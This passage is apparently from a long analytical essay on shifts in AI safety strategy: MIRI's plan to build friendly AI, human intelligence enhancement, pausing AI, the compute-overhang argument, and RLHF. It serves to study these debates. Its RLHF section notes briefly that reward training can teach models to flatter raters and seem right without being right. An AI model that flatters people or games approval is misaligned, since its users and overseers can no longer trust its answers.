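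It also has the weakest evidence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first heard about AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced the company's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. But Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who offered to argue the other side, pointed out that these effects came from talking about AI, which MIRI could have done without planning to build any. DeepMind took a very different technical approach and probably never expected MIRI to succeed. Dai's own advice in 2004, to publicise the danger, would also have drawn attention to AI.

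### Whether any alternative was better

Byrnes agreed that the plan was terrible but argued that its flaws were unavoidable. He said that if an international laboratory built the first superintelligence, its staff would also have to make up their own metaethics, would miss hidden problems, would come within reach of enormous power, and would expose billions of people to a risk those people had not accepted. In his view, someone was going to build it anyway. Another commenter thought that nobody should build AGI, but that if someone was going to anyway, it might be right to get there first with a safer design. Dai replied that people tend to think of themselves as careful and others as reckless.

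Some invented numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Let p be the chance that humanity survives if the careful group builds first, and r the chance if its rivals do. Let q be the chance that a campaign to stop everyone succeeds, and suppose that success means survival. Campaigning is then better than building if

q + (1 − q) × r > p.

If r is 5 percent and p is 20 percent, the campaign needs more than about a 16 percent chance of success. If p falls to 10 percent, it needs only a little over 5 percent. Yudkowsky's old remark that the best project can still kill everyone implies that p may be very low, but it doesn't show that stopping is better unless stopping has some chance of working.

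MIRI's two shifts in outlook fit this closely. Its leaders lowered p as their research failed and raised q as the public began to listen. Dai's arguments were mostly about p, and some of them were available by 2004. But nobody then could have shown that a campaign against a technology few people believed in had even a 5 percent chance. The table therefore lists the foreseeability of that reversal as disputed.

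Other commenters thought Dai had exaggerated MIRI's confidence. Yudkowsky had rejected the main alternative only mildly, and one commenter said he had always given Dai's view a substantial chance of being right. Dai replied by citing an old exchange in which Yudkowsky was ready to take on all the philosophical problems himself, and Dai had asked how anyone would catch his mistakes if he was the team's only philosopher. Both accounts may be accurate, since Yudkowsky could have been unsure of his strategy while trusting his own philosophical work.

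People also disagreed about whether MIRI meant to build anything itself. One commenter saw a large moral difference between trying to take over the world and advising whoever builds a powerful AI to use it to prevent disaster. The former researcher thought it was hard to know how much MIRI expected to do itself. The phrase "as necessary" in the 2013 filing fits either reading. A coder should therefore mark as uncertain who held the earlier plan. This doesn't affect the 2023 reversal, because MIRI gave up the technical route itself and also advised others against it.

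### Making people more intelligent first

Dai preferred to delay AI and enhance human intelligence in the meantime. The proposal was to use cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, and to hold back AI until they had grown up and could work on alignment. In 1993, the writer Vernor Vinge had already listed enhancing human intelligence as one of several possible routes to superhuman intelligence.

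In 2000, Yudkowsky rejected human intelligence amplification (HIA) as too slow, because he didn't expect people whose brains had been modified in childhood to contribute before 2030. He now supports it. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) describes it as one of his main suggestions, if not the main one, for avoiding extinction once governments have gained some time.

This counts as a reversal of the recommended action, but it happened because Yudkowsky's opinion of the other options changed. The old premise that enhancement is slow still holds. A reply to *new cause area human intelligence amplification*, a post proposing that philanthropists fund work on enhancement, notes that a child enhanced today would need 20 to 25 years to become a researcher.

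The essay, written by someone who works on enhancement, uses the reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would lower the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level happened to be the best, so more intelligence probably helps. The essay also argues that good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones. People can build a powerful AI by trial and error, but they may get only one attempt to make the first superintelligence safe, so they have to work out how in advance. Extra intelligence should help most with that work.

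But people with enhanced intelligence might work on the wrong problem. Byrnes thought that existing geniuses had done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, and that a world with more of them would reach the same disaster sooner. Suppose that, at the present pace, AGI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 60 years away. If enhancement doubles the speed of all research, AGI takes 10 years and alignment takes 30, so AGI still comes first. For alignment to come first, enhancement would have to speed it up more than three times as much as it speeds up AGI. The reversal test doesn't account for this because it is about which level of intelligence is best, while the danger depends on which research finishes first.

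Supporters can answer that very intelligent people would see the danger and refuse to build AGI, or would make it embarrassing for others to continue. Byrnes doubted this because, among the people he could observe, intelligence seemed largely unrelated to good judgement about AI. He was more sympathetic to selecting for both personality and intelligence, but the science for that does not exist, and parents would have no special reason to choose the traits that reduce the risk.

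A halt would change the calculation by delaying AGI while work on alignment continued, which is why Yudkowsky recommends combining it with enhancement. Yet the sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which collects possible objections, suggests that enhancement could weaken the halt. Governments can detect large training runs by their chips and electricity use, but theoretical research needs only ordinary computers and good ideas. Theory is also the kind of work that exceptionally able people would speed up most. Enhancement would help regulation less, because legislators would still need just as much time to understand the subject and agree. The sequel doesn't endorse every objection it lists, but this one is hard to dismiss. Enhancement looks useful if a halt can last for decades and cover theory as well as hardware, and fairly useless or harmful if it can't.

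### Slowing AI down

For a long time, most people in AI safety treated a slowdown as impossible rather than undesirable. By 2011 Dai had suggested trying to delay all significant AI projects, and in 2014 Bostrom already leaned toward wanting AI to arrive somewhat later.

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, challenged this in its December 2022 piece *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She responded to a list of objections from the blogger Scott Alexander, including that safety advocates would mainly slow AI in the United States, leaving people elsewhere to decide how it turned out. Another was that criticising AI companies would discourage the most careful ones and leave the field to the reckless. Other critics added that a pause could lead to a faster jump later. Part of Grace's reply was that countries have held back from valuable technologies before, and that they did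 so with human cloning without much explicit coordination.

Her precedents show that restraint is possible, though none of them involved a product that hundreds of millions of people already used. The objection about careful companies is strong against trying to slow AI development by criticizing particular firms, but weaker against a law or treaty that binds all of them.

Within four months, slowing AI down had become a respectable subject. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought it asked for too little. The proposal was modest enough that someone could support it and still expect to build AGI soon afterwards.

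Later proposals were more demanding. In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised March 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argued against building AGI and devoted a chapter to how humanity could avoid it. In October 2025 the Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". Dai observed in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that MIRI's old plan would have failed the same requirement of public consent. The statement did not define how much agreement would count as a consensus, so nobody can say in advance what would end the prohibition.

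In 2026 leaders of AI companies also expressed support for slowing down. Anthropic, for example, said that the world would benefit from having the option of slowing or pausing. But wanting the option is weaker than recommending a pause, and the companies went on developing more capable systems, which is consistent with wanting to slow down only if competitors do. The entry for Anthropic should not be marked "reversed", because neither its recommended action nor its conduct changed.

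For the field as a whole, the entry should be "disputed". Many people had called a slowdown infeasible, but they left no agreed statement to compare with the later ones, and most of those who signed in 2023 or 2025 had not previously argued against slowing down. MIRI is the clear reversal, and the table above already includes it. The main trigger was a change in circumstances, because ChatGPT and its successors gave politicians and voters a reason to pay attention. It is still unknown whether they will agree to a halt. According to Byrnes, even Yudkowsky hopes for a halt of a decade or two at most, after which humanity would again need another plan.

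## Whether faster progress now prevents a sudden jump later

Some people oppose a pause even though they want AI to arrive slowly. They worry that chips would keep getting cheaper during the pause, so progress would jump as soon as it ended. A few went further and concluded that faster progress now is good for safety, because it leaves less unused potential, usually called "overhang", for a sudden jump later. If they are right, much of the ordinary work at AI companies makes the world safer, and slowing it down does harm.

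### What developers can leave unused

*Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) defines overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. This definition covers several situations that people often treat as the same.

The oldest is hardware that exists before the software that could make full use of it. If computers are cheap and plentiful before anyone knows how to write a generally intelligent program, whoever writes the first one can run it on a huge number of machines at once. Language models have a similar gap, because training one takes far more hardware than running it. A reader of the AI Impacts piece estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics processors and could run it on about eight. If so, the training hardware could run about 1,250 copies at once.

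Developers may also train smaller models than they could afford, because a law forbids larger ones or because investors don't yet believe in them. A pause would create this kind of overhang, which AI Impacts suggested measuring in factors of ten of the computing power used to train a model.

Finally, a finished model may have abilities that its makers have not found. For example, models did better at mathematics when people asked them to write out their reasoning step by step. Some users knew this trick well before it became common, and critics of the overhang argument thought progress had been considerably slower because so few people knew it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, disagreed. He said that several people had found the trick independently within two months of the 2020 release of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and that it spread once models were good enough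 to benefit from it.

The same action can shrink one kind of overhang and enlarge another. Training a bigger model uses money and chips that would otherwise have sat idle, but it also creates new abilities that people have yet to discover. Building more chips makes larger training runs possible, but it also means that any sudden improvement in software can be applied to more hardware.

### The argument and its premises

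The case for faster progress now has five steps:

1. Some input to AI, usually hardware, will keep growing whether or not developers use it.
2. If they leave it unused, they will use it up quickly once they have a reason to.
3. If they use it as it becomes available, later progress has to wait for slower things, such as new chip factories.
4. Time is worth more when AI systems are close to being dangerous than it is now.
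5. The time gained later is worth more than the time lost now.

"Slower" here refers to the pace at a given level of capability. The claim is that faster progress now would bring AI to dangerous levels sooner but make it pass through them more gradually, not that it would leave AI less advanced in, say, 2030. Time at those levels is valuable because researchers could study failures in systems like the ones they fear, and because governments respond to abilities they have seen.

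Suppose that bringing AI forward by one day now gives people back b days later, and that a day near the end is worth v times as much as a day now. Speeding up then pays if

b × v > 1.

In 2023 Christiano made rough guesses at both numbers for language model agents, programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model many times. He put v at about 2 and b at 0.5, though he was sympathetic to values of b from 0 to 0.9. His guesses give a product of about 1, so on these grounds alone the speed-up would do neither good nor harm. Across his range for b, the product runs from 0 to 1.8, so his uncertainty about b was enough to change the answer. He called himself ambivalent, and strongly discouraged people from accelerating agents as a way to improve safety.

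Christiano also pointed out that b must average zero over all the inputs to AI. If everything happens a day earlier, the end also comes a day earlier, with no time regained. Speeding up one input can gain time later only if some other input stays scarce. He thought b was probably positive for software and investment in machine learning, but well below zero for the quantity and quality of chips. His version of the argument is therefore a reason not to speed up chip production.

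### From a forecast to a reason for haste

The idea began as part of a forecast. In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake everyone else. Overhangs were only a background consideration, with hardware as the limiting resource, according to Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of alignment research by a former employee of DeepMind and OpenAI. In 2014 Bostrom cited the danger of idle hardware as a reason to want slower hardware progress.

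Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, has a section headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress". If AI is going to transform the world in stages before anyone builds a superintelligence, the early stages have to come sooner. This was a prediction, and someone could accept it without wanting to speed anything up. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over the essay in a long written exchange in 2021.

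A few years later, Christiano used this argument in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* to defend his work at OpenAI on training language models with human feedback. He thought that avoiding the technique would have made people underestimate AI for longer, leading to more abrupt change when they noticed. He also preferred a world in which training a transformative AI costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, because a developer already spending $10 billion will find it harder to multiply its budget by ten.

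Christiano, one of the argument's most careful defenders, judged in retrospect that accelerating AI had probably been beneficial until about the time of GPT-3, around 2020, and harmful since. He thought the world would have been better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, because developers would have used up the easy gains earlier and safety researchers would have had longer to work with such models.

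Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the argument to support the company's strategy in its February 2023 statement on planning for AGI. He favoured an early start partly because there would be less spare computing power, making a slow takeoff more likely. Ngo remembers Altman saying in person, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress in algorithms would reduce a potential compute overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build new chip factories.

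The two positions are hard to reconcile. An early takeoff was supposed to be slow because chips would be scarce, and Altman was now trying to make them plentiful. He could reply that chips add nothing to an overhang if developers use them as soon as factories deliver them, since training runs would then stay close to what developers can afford. But the older worry was a sudden improvement in software, which would still have far more hardware to run on.

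Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. The factory plans don't prove that, since Altman may have changed his mind or never compared the two positions. But OpenAI stood to profit from both faster algorithms and more chips, so his public reasoning is weak evidence for the overhang argument.

### A three-year pause

To illustrate how large a jump a pause might cause, suppose that without a pause, the compute in the largest training run would grow fourfold each year, or 4³ = 64-fold over three years. Suppose also that during a three-year pause only hardware efficiency improves, so that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as the year before. When the pause ends, a developer with its old budget can use 1.4³ ≈ 2.7 times as much compute as before. That is about nine months of growth at the old rate, which leaves the developer 27 months behind where it would have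 been.

To make up the difference at once, the developer would have to multiply its spending by 64/2.7, or about 23. If its last training run before the pause cost $100 million, the next would cost $2.3 billion.

Better methods would close more of the gap. Suppose researchers keep experimenting with small models during a three-year pause, and their discoveries cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Without a pause, effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) would grow 4 × 3 = 12 times a year, or 1,728 times over three years. After the pause, it would jump 27 (three years of better methods) × 2.7, or about 74 times. The developer would still be about 15 months behind, but a 74-fold jump within a few months would be alarming in itself.

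Some estimates are much higher. In a reply to the 2023 essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a reader calculated that a three-year pause would end in a jump of about 32,000 times. The reader assumed that three new generations of graphics cards would each be four times better, for a total factor of 64. Algorithms would improve by the same factor, raising the total to 4,096, and budgets would double every year, multiplying it by another eight.

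The hardware figure is too high. About two years passed between Nvidia's releases of the two generations the reader compared, so three more at that pace would take six years. A more basic problem is that the calculation assumes what it is meant to show, because developers will catch up completely if hardware, algorithms and budgets all grow during a pause exactly as they would have without one.

### What full catch-up would require

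AI Impacts contrasted two simple models of AI progress after a pause. In one, developers immediately return to the underlying curve, as if they had never stopped. In the other, they resume at the old rate and stay behind by the length of the pause. Actual progress would presumably fall somewhere in between, and several conditions would have to hold for developers to catch up almost completely.

For a sudden jump to occur, the restriction would have to end suddenly. A government that raised its ceiling on training runs in steps would release the overhang gradually, which is why AI Impacts recommended planning from the start for the end of a ceiling. If developers could evade the ceiling, they might make the jump while it was still officially in force.

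For a pause to lead to a sudden jump, developers would also need to skip intermediate sizes of training run. Engineers learn from each increase in scale, so a run of 10^28 arithmetic operations goes better if the same people completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. After a pause, they would have to attempt several increases at once or spend time on the intermediate runs.

To make a sudden jump after a pause, AI developers would need money, staff and chips. More capable AI brings in revenue, attracts investors and researchers, and speeds up programming, and a pause would weaken all of these effects. An essay against the overhang argument also predicted that chipmakers would invest less if their largest customers stopped expanding. Its critics answered that people also buy the chips for video games and for running existing AI models, so demand would hardly fall if a law capped only the largest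 training runs.

The critics are probably right that such a narrow cap would create an overhang, because companies would still be selling their existing models and would have strong reasons to buy chips and look for better methods. A broader halt that also covered research and chip production would create a smaller one. A government that chooses the narrow cap because it is easier to pass therefore has more reason to plan how to end it.

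Even a large overhang wouldn't necessarily reduce the time safety researchers have with advanced models. The essay considered someone who expects the last stretch before superintelligence to take about two years in any case. The pause would have shortened that stretch significantly only if developers used up the overhang within months, and they might take longer because they need time to install chips, train models and fix problems. The pause would have been clearly useful if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived during those three years.

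### Overhangs in other technologies

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for past cases in which something outside a technology interrupted its progress, its main input kept improving, and the technology then caught up with its old trend. He went through 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, several hundred graphs in all, and also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

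The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other things. Apart from some progress in 1947, it then changed little until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once private buyers could get them, drivers raised the record very quickly for two years, but it did not quite reach the earlier trend, and progress soon stopped again.

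Fibre-optic cables returned to their old trend after a pause, but the pause came from the technology itself, because the next generation needed three simultaneous design changes while most earlier ones had needed one. Prohibition in the United States was a better test of policy, since the government banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while production methods improved elsewhere. Heninger could not find comparable prices, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

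He suggested that overhangs are rare because governments seldom remove restrictions completely. In 1974, for example, biologists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They resumed the following year under strict guidelines. A ban can also scare off investors and students who don't return when it ends.

Most of the several hundred graphs in Heninger's search include no outside interruption, so they are not evidence about what happens after one. Only a handful of cases test the argument, and one of them partly supports it. The findings suggest that full catch-up is unlikely by default, but a large partial jump remains possible.

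Readers disagreed about whether Heninger had missed a better example in the navies of the 1920s and 1930s. The great powers agreed at the Washington Naval Conference to limit their warships, and the limits lapsed in 1936. One reader counted the equivalent of about seven large American aircraft carriers at the start of World War II and 61 by 1945. Aircraft had improved throughout the period of restraint, so carriers were far more useful when the buildup began.

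Heninger found that the available figures for total tonnage seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but for no other great power. After consulting a writer on naval history, he decided the figures were too unreliable to use, with errors of up to a factor of ten. The writer also objected that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war. With neither the treaties nor the war, it would not have had 30 large carriers in 1945.

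This is a good reason not to blame the treaties for the whole increase. But an AI treaty might also collapse because governments were preparing for war, and they would then spend far more than before. The naval case is therefore weak evidence about a pause that ends on schedule, and somewhat stronger evidence about one that ends in a crisis.

### If software alone drives the progress

The argument that faster progress now prevents a sudden jump later depends on something staying scarce, and Ngo challenges that assumption in *What just happened?*. Safety researchers had found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment, public understanding of AI and the discovery of hidden abilities, each time assuming that something else would hold progress back later. Ngo called this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the supposed bottleneck was always whatever nobody in AI safety had yet decided to work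 on.

Hardware was the most plausible candidate for an input that grows at the same rate regardless of what developers do, but its supply responded to progress in AI. ChatGPT brought many billions of dollars into the field. Ngo cites figures showing that AI investment accounted for 39 percent of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025. If early success pays for more chips, the first step of the argument fails.

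Ngo then argued that the case for faster progress now as a way to prevent a sudden jump later is hard to reconcile with a "software-only singularity", which many of his colleagues now expect. In this scenario, AI systems improve AI software, which makes them better at improving it, and progress explodes without any new chips. Ngo says Christiano is among those who take it seriously. If it can happen on existing hardware, a shortage of new chips will not slow the final stretch, and everyone who sped up software to reduce the hardware overhang brought the explosion closer. Ngo doesn't expect such an explosion himself.

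Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how to supervise AI systems, disagreed with much of Ngo's essay but conceded that the overhang arguments seemed "bad or half-baked in retrospect". He also credited the point about software.

Another commenter gave the best reply, which was that everyone had always agreed that faster progress would bring the explosion forward. The question was how long it would last once it began. AI systems need computing power to run and to test their ideas, so they should improve more slowly with fewer chips. Even an explosion driven by software would therefore be slower if it came earlier, when the world had built fewer chips.

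The reply is sound, but it doesn't show that the trade is worthwhile. Suppose the number of chips doubles every year and the speed of AI-driven research rises with its square root. If the explosion comes three years earlier, it has an eighth of the chips and runs about 2.8 times more slowly, so it lasts 17 months instead of six. People lose 36 months before the explosion and gain 11 during it. That is worthwhile only if each month gained is worth more than 3.3 of the months lost, and Christiano guessed about two.

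The trade gets worse if early success also attracts investment. If the chips arrive three years earlier too, the explosion still lasts six months, and people have lost three years without gaining a slower explosion. Another commenter thought something like this was happening. In this commenter's view, an explosion seemed most likely in the next two or three years, just as investment in hardware was growing fastest, so attempts to use up the overhang had been "approximately pessimally timed". The commenter acknowledged that the outcome was still uncertain.

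A commenter who had once found the overhang argument extremely convincing also took recent events as evidence against it. The commenter thought that if the boom in language models had come four years later, the extra improvement in chips would not have made progress much faster. The illustrative rates support this, since hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year improves 3.8-fold in four years, slightly less than the assumed growth in training compute in a single year. Whether investors would have spent as much on chips during those four years without the boom matters more, but nobody can observe that.

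### A live dispute with a weaker premise

Under the coding rules, the claim that faster progress now makes a later jump less dangerous should count as a live dispute. Its main premise has weakened, because hardware turned out to depend heavily on AI's success. But the reply that an intelligence explosion would be slower with fewer chips still holds, and none of the people discussed here has switched from recommending faster progress to opposing it on these grounds.

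Altman still wanted to build AGI early after he began trying to end the chip shortage that was supposed to make this safe. His recommendation therefore counts as held, although his conduct undercut its premise. Marks gave up the argument but had other reasons for his work. The main count excludes Christiano's view that acceleration turned from good to bad around 2020, although it looks like a reversal. He made that judgement in hindsight, and without an earlier text in which he recommended acceleration, there is no original conclusion to compare it with.

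The related claim that a pause would backfire should be classified separately, as "weakened". Heninger's search and the arithmetic both suggest that progress is unlikely to catch up completely after a pause, but a large jump remains plausible if a government caps only the biggest training runs and then lifts the cap all at once.

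## Which kind of AI safety research should prepare for

Any argument about how fast AI will arrive assumes something about what kind of AI it will be. Safety researchers had to guess early which kind to prepare for, because the methods for making a hand-written program safe differ from those for a neural network, whose behaviour results from training. Before about 2018, few of them expected large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting human text, to become as capable as they have.

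### The expected routes

MIRI's early plans assumed that designers would write the self-improving seed AI from a theory of intelligence. Anyone who expected this had good reason to start with mathematical questions, such as how an agent can keep its goals while it rewrites its own code. According to *What just happened?*, Nate Soares explained in 2015 that MIRI chose its problems by asking what its researchers would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler.

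Brain emulation required different work. A faithful copy of a person would have that person's values, so the task was to improve scanning and neuroscience, and to choose carefully whom to copy. The main worry, which Bostrom raised in *Superintelligence*, was that partial success might let someone build a brain-like AI before full emulation worked, and that nobody would understand that AI.

DeepMind's leaders expected intelligence to come from agents that learn by acting. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it. AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go this way, playing millions of games against itself. Around 2018, a small group at DeepMind was developing Gaia, a huge virtual world. Its agents would hunt and eat each other, retracing parts of evolution, but Ngo doesn't think anything came of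 the project.

On this route, safety researchers had to work out how to give the agents good goals. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, it wasn't clear how to teach human values to a system that had learned by trial and error in a simulation. In 2019 Ngo worked with Jan Leike and Miljan Martic at DeepMind on one approach, training virtual characters to follow written instructions.

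DeepMind paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, thought language had limited value without experience of the world. Geoffrey Irving, who joined from OpenAI, replied that people have that experience and have put much of what they know into text. In 2020 Irving helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first LLM.

### A theory of agency first

Christiano argued that safety research should prepare for "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI built without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He disagreed with those who thought useful safety work had to wait until they knew more about what powerful AI would look like. He also disagreed with researchers, especially at MIRI, who thought aligning a prosaic system was probably infeasible.

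Ngo thinks Christiano turned out to be right about the route to AGI. Developers have come much closer to AGI by making neural networks bigger and training them better, without a new theory of intelligence. But MIRI's case for theory also rested on the premise that nobody could align a powerful system without understanding intelligence far better, and progress in building AI doesn't refute that premise. In a reply to Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Yudkowsky called the success of deep learning "a huge update against alignment success" because neural networks are so opaque.

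Ngo now favours research on agency because the resulting theory might help to align a neural network, even one built without it. Christiano's framework left out this possibility. Ngo suspects that Christiano treated building an AI and aligning it as consecutive steps, whereas developers apply alignment techniques throughout training. The name "prosaic AI alignment" added to the confusion because it could mean aligning a prosaic AI or aligning any AI by prosaic methods.

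Others doubt that theory deserves priority. A participant in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021) complained of repeatedly having to tell stressed newcomers that they could work on alignment without mastering decision theory. Marks, the Anthropic researcher who disputed much of Ngo's essay, thinks people overrate their ability to recognise progress by argument alone. He would rather test insights by whether they help with a practical task. His worry is fair in a field with few experiments, but it applies equally to anyone who is confident that theory won't be needed. Research on agency is still a reasonable bet, but the claim that it must come first has lost much of its support.

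### Getting a machine to understand human values

In a parable by Yudkowsky, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre. Throwing her out of the building would grant the wish, but the wisher also wanted her alive and unburned, and every correction to the wish leaves out something else that people care about. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the example of the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron.

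By 2023 GPT-4 usually did what people meant, and Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI should therefore consider alignment easier than it had before. He distinguished three things that people often confuse: whether a system understands human values, whether people can consult it for a reliable judgement of which outcomes are good, and whether it acts to bring those outcomes about. He claimed that MIRI had expected the second to be hard to achieve, and that GPT-4 was already close to being as good a judge of outcomes as an ordinary person. He did not claim that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to fail to understand people.

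Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting it to prefer those things. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because it makes them a small target that is hard to hit when shaping a machine's goals.

The old texts support part of what each side says. In the 2017 talk, Soares said most of the critical work was designing a good process for learning values and connecting it correctly to the part of the machine that acts. In its technical agenda from the same year, MIRI warned that a system able to work out its operators' goals would not necessarily pursue them. So MIRI treated specifying values as a serious problem, but it also said all along that a system's understanding of those values was not enough.

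MIRI was most clearly wrong about timing. In 2010, Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would become so good at language before it could match people in general science, but he asked how anyone would use those abilities to align a superintelligence.

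One commenter on Barnett's post suggested measuring a goal's complexity relative to a trained model. Let K(V) be the length of the shortest program that computes human judgements V from scratch, and K(V | M) the length of the shortest program that does so with access to a trained model M. K(V) is enormous, but K(V | M) may be tiny, because the program only has to query the model for which outcome is better. Let W be whatever makes human raters approve. K(W | M) may be just as small, and V and W agree on nearly every example that raters can check. Training on those examples therefore does not determine which of the two goals a system will end up with.

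A critic objected that "phone a random person and ask what is good" is also a short program, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Barnett's supporters replied that a stranger would be slow and lack context, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decisions. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't explain how to keep the system deferring to the model's judgement as the system becomes more capable.

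Other commenters asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. One would say that a brain emulation really cares about things, but doubted that current AI works similarly enough. Another accepted that current models care about people's preferences and said the problem was to make powerful models care robustly. Those models would have to care about nothing that conflicts with people's preferences, behave well in unfamiliar situations and keep doing so under much stronger optimisation. This commenter would be more optimistic if developers could make a model that nobody could trick into misbehaving, without relying on separate filters.

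Yudkowsky saw one small piece of good news in LLMs, that developers might be able to make human-readable sentences central to how an AI thinks. A critic of MIRI gave the same example when Bensinger asked for concrete benefits. Developers could force a system to reason in text and then read that text. For a few years, this was probably the most useful feature of LLMs for safety research.

### An abrupt takeoff

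If the first dangerous AI arrives suddenly, researchers can't learn from its mistakes, and their methods have to work the first time, which was a strong reason to begin with theory. If AI improves gradually, researchers can study failures in weaker systems and adjust their methods for each new system.

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of about 19 percent, compared with roughly 3 percent in recent decades, so even in a "slow" takeoff the world economy would grow much faster than it ever has. Many people associated MIRI with a far more extreme scenario, in which a program improves itself to superintelligence within days or months, before anyone has built anything comparable.

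That scenario has not come true, since several companies now sell very capable systems and release better ones every few months. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviewed Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI progress. Yudkowsky had objected that a new paradigm would make her calculations irrelevant. No new paradigm had appeared by 2026, although progress sped up around 2024 when developers began letting models use more computing power on each answer.

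Progress was smooth but much faster than Cotra expected. Her model and a 2023 successor assumed that effective compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by about 10.7. Over five years, the first rate gives a 600-fold increase and the second a 140,000-fold increase. The largest error was in how quickly researchers would find better methods, the part Cotra had said she had studied least.

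People still disagree about who predicted this better. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one person said Christiano and several others had described the path of AI fairly accurately. Another replied that Christiano had lost a bet with Yudkowsky about the International Mathematical Olympiad and now put the chance of a slow takeoff, by his own definition, at only 40 percent. A third pointed out that Yudkowsky's 2008 paper on AI risk took no firm position on speed and mainly urged people to prepare for the fastest plausible case.

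That last reading matters most for research strategy. The strong prediction that a single program would leap ahead of everything else has failed for the systems built so far. The advice to prepare for a fast takeoff can still be sound, because it only requires that a fast takeoff remain plausible, and Christiano's 40 percent estimate suggests that it does.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

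At DeepMind, Ngo heard colleagues argue that LLMs were a safer path to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning, and that speeding up LLMs would therefore help. An LLM learns from human writing, so it starts out with something like human concepts, and it can reason in words that people can read. An agent that learns from rewards may find any strategy that earns them, including ones its designers would object to.

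Safety researchers then combined the two. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has five steps:

1. Developers train a model to predict text. It can continue almost any document but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions.
2. People write examples of good answers, and the developers train the model to imitate them.
3. The model produces several answers to the same request, and people choose the ones they prefer.
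4. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
5. The developers use reinforcement learning to make the first model's answers score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from how it behaved after the second step.

In the fourth step, if answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

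1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

With scores of 2 and 1, the probability is about 73 percent. The developers adjust the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. In the fifth step, they maximise the average of

r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where y is an answer, π(y) is the probability that the new model gives it, π₀(y) is the probability before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

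The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. Training a model too hard to raise its score will produce answers that score well but that people dislike. OpenAI researchers measured this effect in a paper on summarising text, and Yudkowsky praised them for anticipating the failure and then checking how bad it was. But even a perfect reward model would only predict what raters approve of. Raters can miss errors and like flattery, so RLHF can teach a model to seem right without being right, which is the same difference as between V and W.

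Ngo doubts that the people who called LLMs safer were sincere. He argues that anyone afraid of reinforcement learning should have been reluctant to pioneer RLHF, yet alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all scaled up language models and then applied RLHF to them. But someone could reasonably fear an agent that learned everything from rewards in a simulation and still accept a limited amount of reinforcement learning, with a penalty to keep the model close to human text.

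The comparison has become less useful since then, because developers now also use reinforcement learning to teach LLMs mathematics, programming and long tasks. The more of a model's ability comes from rewards, the less reassuring it is that the model started with human writing. Christiano was uncertain, but thought RLHF was probably no more dangerous than pure imitation in an equally useful model. Marks still believes LLMs are safer than the AI systems that might have been developed instead.

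### Whether safety work mainly sped up commercial AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to follow instructions, which also makes it a better product. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 as a step towards harder problems, especially how people could supervise AI systems whose work they can't judge unaided. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he defended this work by arguing that researchers should solve basic problems first. He argued that until someone had tried RLHF, nobody could show where it failed, and few people outside the field would take an objection to it seriously.

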